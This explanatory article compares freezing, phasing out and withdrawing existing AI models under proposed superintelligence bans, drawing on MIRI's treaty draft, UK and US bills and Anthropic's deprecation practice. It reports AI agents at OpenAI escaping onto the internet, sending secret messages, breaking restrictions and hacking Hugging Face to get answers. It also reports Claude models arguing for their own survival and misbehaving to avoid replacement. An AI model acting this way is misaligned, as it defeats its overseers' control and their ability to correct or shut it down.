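# Freezing or withdrawing existing AI models under a ban on superintelligence

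## What a freeze and a withdrawal would each require

A ban on superintelligence is a law or treaty that forbids building AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of the argument about such bans concerns systems that do not exist yet, but whoever drafts a ban also has to decide what happens to the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) that companies already sell. One option is a freeze, which lets existing models keep running but forbids making them, or their successors, more capable. The other is a withdrawal, a legal order to stop serving the models, at once or by a set date.

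People who worry about AI catastrophes have disagreed for some years about whether to withdraw existing models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarized a 2023 debate on pausing AI in which participants commonly pictured governments banning new models above roughly the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and leaving smaller ones alone. One participant, David Manheim, was surprised that a "non-trivial group" wanted to go back to before GPT-4 for safety reasons.

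### How a hosted model reaches its users

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, a step engineers call inference to distinguish it from training. For most of the strongest models, only the developer and a few cloud companies have the weights, and they load copies onto AI chips in data centres. When a user types a question, an app sends it to one of those data centres, where the chips use the weights to compute an answer and send it back, so the user's phone never holds the model.

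Other companies' software reaches the same chips through an API, a connection that accepts requests and returns answers. A bank's chatbot, for example, is often another company's model with a small amount of the bank's own code added. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells them directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of those partners set their own end dates, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Providers can therefore retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic's own API stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, while Databricks, a data company that resells access to models, gave its pay-per-token customers until 9 October. A withdrawal order would have to bind every company that holds the weights.

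That list is still short, which is why a developer can take a hosted model away from everyone within hours, simply by no longer answering requests to it. On Anthropic's API, a request to a retired model returns a 404, the same error code as a missing web page. Anything built on the model breaks at that moment. Make lets customers chain software into automatic routines, and its *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned them that routines relying on Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. A developer can't shut off an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall such a model after release.

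### What a ban can forbid

A ban can apply separately to training new models, training old ones further, serving old ones to users, and keeping their weights. A developer can serve a model for years without training it further, or store the weights without serving the model to anyone. The treaty draft described in *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets separate limits even for the two kinds of training. It prohibits any training above 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, above 10^23 FLOP.

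Put together, the four points of control give five main options, from mildest to strictest.

| Option | Training more capable models | Making existing models more capable | Serving existing models | Keeping their weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Freeze with limits on use | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed for permitted uses | Allowed |
| Phase-out | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed until a set date | Allowed, unless the law adds destruction |
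| Immediate withdrawal, weights stored | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Destruction of weights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under a plain freeze, a small company whose software checks contracts by sending them to a frontier model through an API would notice nothing at first. The freeze would matter to it only months later, when an expected upgrade did not arrive. The developer would immediately have to halt any training run meant to produce a stronger model and decide which changes to the running model still count as maintenance. Fixing a faulty safety filter is presumably allowed and teaching the model a new skill is not, but much ordinary work is harder to classify.

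Limits on use would allow the contract checks to continue but restrict riskier work. A law might forbid customers to let a model do AI research or probe computer networks without supervision. The developer would then have to recognise and refuse such requests, which would require filters, logs and someone to inspect the logs. If the contract company also sold an agent that negotiated by e-mail on its own, it might lose that feature and keep the rest.

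Under a phase-out, the company learns on Monday when the product will stop working. It has until then to find a replacement, whether that means using a weaker model that the law still permits, switching to conventional software or hiring more lawyers. Under immediate withdrawal, the product stops working on Monday morning. If the developer has stored the weights, it can load them onto chips and resume service if lawmakers change their minds or somebody shows that the model is safe.

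Destroying a model's weights looks the same to customers as storing them, but anyone who wanted the model back would have to train it again, which the ban may forbid. Destruction is also hard to verify. Weights can be copied like any other computer file, and an inspector who watches a company delete its declared copies can't tell whether there are others. If the weights are stored instead, a thief can steal them, and a later government can put the model back into service with little effort.

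### Developers already retire models

Developers already switch models off routinely. Anthropic retired eight Claude models between January and November 2026. It promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Models now usually stay in service for not much more than a year. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, has the date 5 August 2025 in its technical name, and Anthropic retired it on 5 August 2026. OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated or shutdown, and also publishes the dates in advance. Developers retire models mostly because of cost. Each extra model needs its own capacity, and Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in line with the number of models served.

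Anthropic also promised there to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Old Claude models are therefore already withdrawn with their weights stored, the fourth option in the table, though no law requires it. Retirement can also be partial. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how the company formally retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept offering it to paying subscribers, and to others through the API on request.

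Customers can tolerate these retirements because each comes with a replacement, usually a better one. Databricks told customers that from 19 November 2026 it would redirect requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same price, so some of them may never have noticed the change. If a law withdrew every frontier model, providers could offer only weaker replacements, or none.

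A freeze would also disturb this routine. At the start of December 2026 Anthropic listed sixteen active models, and under a freeze it could never add a stronger one. Models that their developer expected to replace after a year or so might run for ten years, keeping the flaws they had on the day of the ban unless the law allowed repairs.

Under a freeze, the typical user could still end up with a better model, even though no model became more capable. To save money, a developer could keep retiring its older models and moving their customers to the strongest one that existed when the ban began. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to allow this, and whether developers could bring back models they had retired before the ban.

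### The choice in current bills

Until recently these questions were theoretical. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures, according to a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, by Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who also signed. Bills followed within a year, including one unveiled by American lawmakers on 23 September 2026 that would make the ban permanent (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

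The British bill came two weeks earlier, on 8 September, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister to back it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Without government support it is unlikely to pass, as bills of this type very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). It is still worth reading closely because it is a complete statutory text. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*), and the definition that Pinsent Masons quotes from the introduced version matches the group's draft almost word for word.

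ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* does not mention existing models. Clause 3 defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Clause 9 makes it a crime to deploy or operate such a system intentionally. A model already on sale is therefore lawful unless it meets this definition, whatever its age. The scope of the definition is open to argument, because a system that can "circumvent" the police and do serious damage need not be better than humans at nearly everything. A prosecutor might try to apply it to a model that was merely very good at breaking into government networks.

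The draft is much closer to a freeze in how it treats further training. Clause 7 bans activities designed to materially improve any of four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Each skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. An individual who breaks this rule faces up to life in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If training aimed at something else materially improves one of the four skills, clause 8 presumes that the risk was substantial, and the question becomes whether the developer gave it due consideration. Making a model better at contract law therefore stays legal as long as its hacking does not also improve. Developers may find it hard to improve one without the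 other, and clause 13 would require regulations on how to manage such spillovers.

The draft also limits how existing models can be used. Clause 14 forbids intentional work towards automated AI research. On a natural reading, this prohibits a laboratory from letting one of today's models choose and run its own AI experiments without a person approving each stage beforehand.

The draft would let ministers order a withdrawal. Under clause 26, the home secretary may order a company to stop using a system if the company has probably broken the law, or is likely to, and if continued use risks contributing to superintelligence. Clause 29 doesn't require a breach. The minister need only reasonably believe that one of the four skills in a company's model has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the order is necessary to reduce that risk. The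 order lasts up to six months. The minister can renew it after giving Parliament reasons, and must consider whether a milder measure would be enough. This kind of power would be new in Britain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The draft provides for destruction only after a conviction. Clause 17 then obliges the court to have the relevant weights destroyed, including backups, unless investigators need them.

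Under clause 38, nobody commits an offence solely through activities carried out wholly abroad, and the committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models. The draft would take effect three months after royal assent, with no separate timetable for models already in service. The contract company's software would keep working on that day. It would stop only if a minister issued an order against the model behind it and enough of the work of running that model took place in Britain for the order to carry a penalty.

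## The case for letting existing models run

ControlAI's draft bill leaves today's models on sale without mentioning them. The most detailed treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), deliberately lets people keep using existing models. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at MIRI, which is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field and expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The case for freezing existing models rather than withdrawing them therefore doesn't depend on thinking the danger is small.

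### What the MIRI draft permits

The draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP applies to training new models. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over the training code, give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

No article of the agreement forbids anyone to run a model that predates it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people may go on using such models even if their original training exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Article II treats any further training of these models as post-training, so the lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to it.

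| Computation in one training run | New model | Model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Forbidden |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The coalition could make exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars.

For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Once the agreement took effect, nobody could train it again from scratch, but anyone who had the weights could keep running it. Its developer could also train those weights further, as long as each run used less than 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the original training compute.

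Approval is required much earlier, at a third of one percent. MIRI puts the cost of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars, so the inspectors' powers begin at roughly $10,000 worth of computation. An American company that wanted to retrain a model to stop it from helping with some new kind of fraud might need a Chinese official's signature. Under an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a developer could normally go ahead if the international agency had not replied within 30 days.

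Because the ceiling is a fixed number, it is tightest for the models that took the most computation to train. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, so a run at the ceiling would use less than 1% of the computation in its original training. But the ceiling applies to each run separately, and the draft sets no lifetime limit for a model. Thirty runs at the ceiling on DeepSeek-V3 would use as much computation as its original training. The inspectors could refuse the later runs if they kept count.

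### What it would take to keep them running

Existing models also need chips, and the draft lets chip owners keep using them under supervision. Article VII requires anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) to accept continuous inspection, mainly to check that nobody is using them for forbidden training. "There are legitimate reasons to use these chips to run existing AI services," Scher and colleagues write, giving ChatGPT as an example. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. But if inspectors couldn't establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A data centre could therefore have to stop running an old model because the inspection methods were inadequate, even if nobody objected to the model.

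Article VI would let chip factories stay open under monitoring. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a ban on making new ones would gradually turn a freeze into a phase-out. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another online supplement to the same book, discusses stopping production and running existing AIs on old chips under monitoring. Users would presumably lose service as those chips wore out. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the coalition's governing council, at first just the United States and China, could limit yearly production but would aim to allow replacements and modest growth.

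The cost of running the old models would also fall much more slowly than it has recently. Article VIII restricts research into more efficient AI chips, and into training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The commentary extends the restriction to inference algorithms. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

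The draft is weakest on what happens if an existing model turns out to be dangerous. Article XIII lets the coalition's technical body test models and use the results to revise the thresholds. Scher and colleagues also want it to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. But the article covers models that come out of declared training or post-training, so a model that nobody has retrained since the agreement began could escape testing. The draft also has no specific procedure for withdrawing an existing model that proves dangerous. Article I bans the deployment of superintelligence, and Article XI lets the council restrict AI activities after a violation. If a model was merely more dangerous than people had thought, and its owner had broken no rule, Washington and Beijing would probably have to agree on a new measure.

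Appendix C describes how governments might reach the agreement in stages, and it barely mentions existing models. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for certain purposes, such as a first cyberattack on the other's power grid or hospitals. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and the hardware that runs them. Neither step would interrupt ordinary use of existing models, and the training ban would come only after both.

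### Why spare them

Scher and colleagues present the choice as an attempt to preserve "the safe use of existing AI models" while balancing benefits and drawbacks. They admit that "it may not balance them optimally". Their reasons are scattered through the commentary, but together they make a fairly strong argument.

The draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In November 2025, MIRI believed that frontier models weren't yet dangerous in the sense that matters for the agreement, though it thought they might be close to some of the capabilities it worries about. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and by the time its developer finds out, it may be too late to contain. But developers, customers and attackers have had months to discover what a model already on sale can do. MIRI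 compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. Halting development in this way doesn't require withdrawing existing models.

The agreement would let DeepSeek-V3 run but forbid anyone to train a new model with the same computation, because developers keep getting more capability out of each FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the true rate is faster. After two years at the slower rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 9 × 10^24, three times what went into DeepSeek-V3. A new model could therefore stay within the limit and still be much stronger than DeepSeek-V3. The agreement's research restrictions are meant to stop this progress, but much of it could happen before they take effect.

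A freeze also takes less away from people than a withdrawal. The contract-checking company would miss future upgrades but keep a product that works. Governments would find a freeze easier to agree to because they could tell voters that nobody would lose a tool they already used.

The draft is meant to make continued use of existing models a reason to join. Only members could own large groups of AI chips, and non-members would have trouble buying any. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could also cut non-members off from AI models served through APIs. This approach is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher described civil nuclear power as a sort of compensation for countries that agreed to go without nuclear weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, though India, Pakistan and Israel never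 joined and North Korea left.

Many countries that signed the nuclear treaty stood to gain a technology they didn't yet have, but a country that already runs AI models in its own data centres would gain little by joining an AI agreement. The offer would work only if the coalition could credibly threaten that country's supply of chips. Nobody has tested whether letting existing models run would win over the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development on any terms.

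Governments have sometimes agreed to give up weapons they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and under the START treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each phased out more than four thousand warheads. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for setting a limit below the existing maximum, though their own proposal doesn't include scrapping. Unlike commercial AI models, these warships and warheads belonged to governments and had no paying customers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is closer to a freeze. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of bigger warheads but did not restrict existing ones.

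Scher and colleagues conclude that governments can't feasibly stop people from using models whose weights have already been released, although they can prevent large modifications. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. A withdrawal would mainly affect hosted models, and customers who lost one could switch to a model they had downloaded.

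A withdrawal would be hard to enforce against private use. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, so the model would fit on a group of chips small enough to escape inspection. But a group that size could serve only a modest number of people. A public service with millions of users needs large data centres, where this agreement would place inspectors anyway. A withdrawal could therefore end most mass use of open-weight models, even if it couldn't reach every copy.

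### When running a model becomes the danger

Scher and colleagues write, however, that governments must control inference as well as training if somebody has already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, or one that could substantially automate AI development. The second kind of model could help to find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. Their agreement is designed for a world in which neither kind of model exists yet, and they urge governments to stop before one does.

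One argument for letting existing models run is that controls on inference are more invasive than controls on training. An inspector can tell fairly easily whether chips are training a new model, but it is much harder to tell whether an existing model is helping with forbidden research, since that depends on what people ask it to do. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* adds that running an AI takes far less hardware than training one. If a model could automate parts of AI research, people could copy it and run it in many more places than inspectors could watch.

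In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. That judgement is now well over a year old, and models have improved a lot since. MIRI didn't expect it to hold for long. In November 2025 it thought it plausible that AIs could do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years, and it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later, so the agreement might come into force just as the judgement stopped being true. MIRI's May 2026 summary nevertheless kept the same three thresholds.

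The people who make the best-developed case for a freeze don't claim that a model should stay in service just because it was on sale before the ban. If one of today's models can already do much of the work of AI research, their reasoning implies that it needs limits on how people use it, and perhaps stricter measures.

### How other proposals treat existing models

A treaty's wording can decide whether existing models stay in use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same starting limit as MIRI, 10^24 FLOP, but applies it to much more than training. States would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above it. The treaty makes no exception for existing models, so the natural reading is that companies would have to withdraw those above the limit and, since possession is also forbidden, destroy the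 weights. GPT-4, which was on sale when Miotti wrote, was above the limit. It would also be illegal to own DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI would let anyone keep running.

Miotti also expects the limit to fall as algorithms improve. States would review it every year, and each reduction could outlaw models that were lawful the year before. Under MIRI's rules, a lower threshold would restrict future training but leave older models in service.

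It is unclear whether PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would let existing models keep running. The group would forbid the training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (its individual weights), if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or if its developer expected it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The rule on deployment matters more for existing models. An international agency would have to approve each deployment after tests for dangerous capabilities, but PauseAI doesn't say whether models already in service would need approval. If so, every model now on sale would have to pass the tests or be withdrawn. Otherwise, a company could keep selling a model far stronger than GPT-4 while the law forbade anyone to train another.

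*A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti co-wrote for ControlAI, would also allow a company to deploy an AI system only with a valid justification that the system is safe. If this rule were applied to existing models, each developer would have to make the case for its own products, so there would be no general freeze or withdrawal.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP and the computation used to run a model at 10^20 FLOP per second. The largest known training runs of 2025 used about half the permitted amount, so the models of that time could have stayed in use. The second cap, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed, would still let a company sell an existing model but would limit how much computing power anyone could use to run it. MIRI's draft sets a training threshold a thousand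 times lower but has no equivalent limit on running models.

### Anthropic's voluntary delay

No government has imposed a freeze, but one developer has voluntarily paused some of its work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, but it kept selling the models it had already released.

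For customers, Anthropic's six-week training delay is much like the first weeks of a legal freeze, since their current products keep working and the next one is late. But it slows AI development far less than a freeze would, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have made no such promise. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is a reason to doubt the value of short delays by single companies, but it is little guide to the effect of a freeze that bound every developer and also restricted research, as MIRI's would. Scher and colleagues think even a pause by the whole United States might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

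As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say governments would have to control this kind of inference once models became good enough at such research. The wait applies only to new models, so Anthropic's researchers can keep using existing ones for that work in the meantime.

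## The case for taking existing models out of service

People who want existing models out of service argue that any model a ban leaves running could help someone build the models it forbids. Stop AI, an American protest group that has barricaded the entrances of AI companies' offices, has asked governments to get rid of today's models.

### Stop AI's demand

In a proposal, Stop AI calls on governments to make AI companies "destroy any existing general-purpose AI model" and to permanently ban the development of new ones. The group counts "any model with capabilities equivalent to or exceeding Open AI's Chat GPT-4" as general-purpose. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the order would cover nearly every leading chatbot on sale today and many models that people have downloaded.

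Stop AI sets its limit there because GPT-4 could learn tasks that nobody had specifically programmed it to perform. The group thinks this generality could in principle let a model automate AI research, and that superintelligence could follow quickly. It also thinks no experiment could show that such a system would stay safe forever. If that's right, passing a safety test or running for years without causing harm would not be a reason to keep a model in service.

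Stop AI's proposal would require companies to destroy immediately any neural network that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Networks above 10^12 FLOP would be phased out more slowly "to prevent infrastructure collapse", though the group adds that such a collapse would be better than human extinction. The lower limit looks like a mistake. Stop AI compares it with the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but that power is a speed, measured in operations per second, while a training limit is a total number of operations. A single H100 chip performs 10^12 operations in about a thousandth of a second. Taken literally, the limit would phase out spam filters, speech recognition and almost everything else that uses a neural network.

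Stop AI's proposal is undated but probably from around the start of 2025, since it mentions OpenAI's o3 model and quotes a remark from November 2024. The group has since spoken of banning superintelligence and may no longer want to destroy every model at GPT-4's level. A law could have nearly the same effect without mentioning existing models.

### How a definition can withdraw a model

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, might take existing models out of service. According to their summary of 3 September 2026, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also cover systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

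OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. The term usually means an AI that is about as good as humans at most mental work. If Brockman was right, Astra arguably met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence on the day they announced it.

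The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition of superintelligence before they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so matching people would no longer be enough. A system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity would also count. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier Senate bill, has a stricter test. A system must show every characteristic on a list, or be easy to modify so that it does.

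The Sanders-Casar bill's rule on "precursor" traits could affect existing models much more than its definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as defining a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. Deployment includes a company's internal use. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify a system's own functions.

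When the sponsors unveiled the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason points out that these are two of the banned traits, so by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw models now in use. Because the bill also bans possession, a developer would have to destroy a model's weights rather than store them, as would anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits. Deceiving humans is another banned trait, and it could extend the ban to quite weak models, because a chatbot doesn't need to be very capable to mislead somebody. If read literally, the bill comes close to Stop AI's position.

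The bill can also be read more mildly. Casar said it would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, writes that no AI on the market meets the definition of superintelligence, and that people who build apps on AI are not the target. His evidence is weak because his claim that the best language models still fail tasks a competent intern can handle was already out of date when he wrote it in October. His conclusion about superintelligence could still be right, but it doesn't settle whether a model has one of the six traits.

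The pause on advanced AI is more lenient toward existing models. It covers systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, starts immediately, and ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as a pause on development, so companies could presumably keep selling finished models. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department before building or selling advanced AI. If this applies to models already on sale, the department could withdraw one by refusing its developer a charter.

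The literal reading seems stronger for the best current models, because the rule requires only one trait and the sponsors have said that today's models have two. Casar's assurance is compatible with that reading, since plenty of AI has none of the traits. Developers might withdraw models before a court decides whether the ban covers them. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve the company. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An executive who kept a model on sale after its capacity to hack became public would be taking a large personal risk. Precautionary withdrawals could therefore remove many models that a court would have allowed.

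The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but its rule on automated research might survive in a later one. In November, Casar said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. A short law that copied only the research trait and the ban on possession and deployment could still take the strongest models out of service.

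### What the argument rests on

Neither Stop AI nor the bill's sponsors set out a full argument for withdrawal, but one can build a fairly strong argument from several separate claims.

| Claim | What it would justify | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Some models in use are already dangerous | Withdrawing those models | Whether the models now in use are safe to leave running |
| Governments can't reliably remove dangerous models one at a time | Withdrawing a whole class of models | Ordering single models offline |
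| Capability keeps rising under a freeze | Withdrawing the strongest models, even if they are safe today | Whether a running model can be held at a fixed capability |
| A permitted industry will work to end the ban | Withdrawing profitable models, even harmless ones | What developers earn from existing models and how they would lobby |
| Sparing products already in use weakens a ban | Setting an end date for existing models | What earlier bans show about sparing products already in use |
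| People would lose less than the danger is worth | Needed for every kind of withdrawal | What users and businesses would lose |

The sponsors rely on recent incidents to argue that existing models are dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios, this happened during a safety exercise, and the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

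The incident is alarming, but it took place inside OpenAI, so an order to stop selling a model wouldn't have prevented it. A withdrawal would have to cover internal use too, as the Sanders-Casar rule on precursors does. One incident also doesn't show that every model of similar ability is too dangerous to run. If governments can find the dangerous ones and take them offline, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, the rest could stay in service.

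Existing models could become more capable even under a freeze, which is a reason to withdraw them even if they aren't dangerous now. Customers can give a frozen model better scaffolding (the tools, memory and instructions it works with), which lets it do more without any change to its weights. MIRI's draft treaty would also let a developer retrain an old model repeatedly if inspectors approved each run. More seriously, an existing model can help with research that the law forbids. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A freeze would make much of that research illegal but leave the models that help with it in service.

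Withdrawal would also make cheating slower and easier to spot. Under a freeze, companies would keep enormous data centres running to serve their customers, and a government that decided to leave the treaty could switch the chips in them to training almost immediately. If nobody could serve frontier models, companies would have much less reason to own so many chips, and inspectors would have fewer busy data centres to check. This advantage would shrink if companies used the same data centres to run weaker models, so a withdrawal would probably need limits on chips as well.

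The last claim about danger is that companies can spend what they earn from existing models on lobbying against the ban, even if the models are perfectly safe. Stop AI's proposal would deal with this by disbanding any company devoted solely to creating general-purpose AI.

Withdrawing hosted models could reduce safety by moving some risky use where developers can't monitor it. Scher and colleagues' treaty commentary implies that customers who lose a hosted model may download an open-weight one. The developer of a hosted model can filter requests, keep logs and cut off abusive customers, but a copy on someone's own computer has these safeguards only if the owner adds them. Most customers who switch would have harmless uses, though, such as checking contracts.

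### Storing the weights or destroying them

Storage appeals to lawmakers who aren't sure they are right, because they can reverse it. Researchers can also test stored models with new methods. Someone who invents a better test for hidden goals in 2030 will want to try it on the models of 2026, particularly any that misbehaved.

In its November 2025 commitments, Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping model weights. Some users value a particular model, researchers still have things to learn from old ones, and models might have interests that matter morally, which Anthropic treats as an open question. It also cited safety, because some Claude models in fictional test scenarios had argued for their own survival when they faced replacement, and had occasionally misbehaved to avoid it. Anthropic promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models,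 but didn't promise to act on them. If the Sanders-Casar ban on possession covers today's models, the company couldn't keep its promise to preserve them.

Some people oppose retiring models at all, even with the weights in storage. They argue that a company which can bring a model back may never do so, and that the working habits and communities around the model are lost in the meantime. They also worry that because new models learn partly from text about old ones, a history of shutdowns might teach them to treat developers as opponents. The evidence for this is thin, and supporters of a ban can argue from the same tests that a model which resists being switched off should be switched off while that is still easy. Sanders' office lists subverting shutdown commands among the abilities that the law should ban. The objections count heavily against destroying the weights, because nobody can undo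 that if models turn out to matter morally.

The case for destroying a withdrawn model's weights is mainly that someone might steal them or be tempted to use them again. At present an old model loses value as better ones appear. Under a lasting ban there would be no better ones, so the stored weights of the best withdrawn model could become more valuable each year to criminals, intelligence agencies and the company that made them. Storage is still much safer than keeping the model in service, because a company that serves a model has to load its weights onto many networked chips, while a stored copy can be kept on a few drives in a vault. The company could also encrypt the copy and divide the key among several governments, so that none could restart the model alone.

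Temporary storage can last a long time. After smallpox was eradicated, governments kept the remaining declared stocks of the virus at one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying them in 1999, but it has postponed their destruction ever since, largely because some scientists still want the virus for research. Withdrawn AI models would have similar defenders, some with a financial interest in keeping them.

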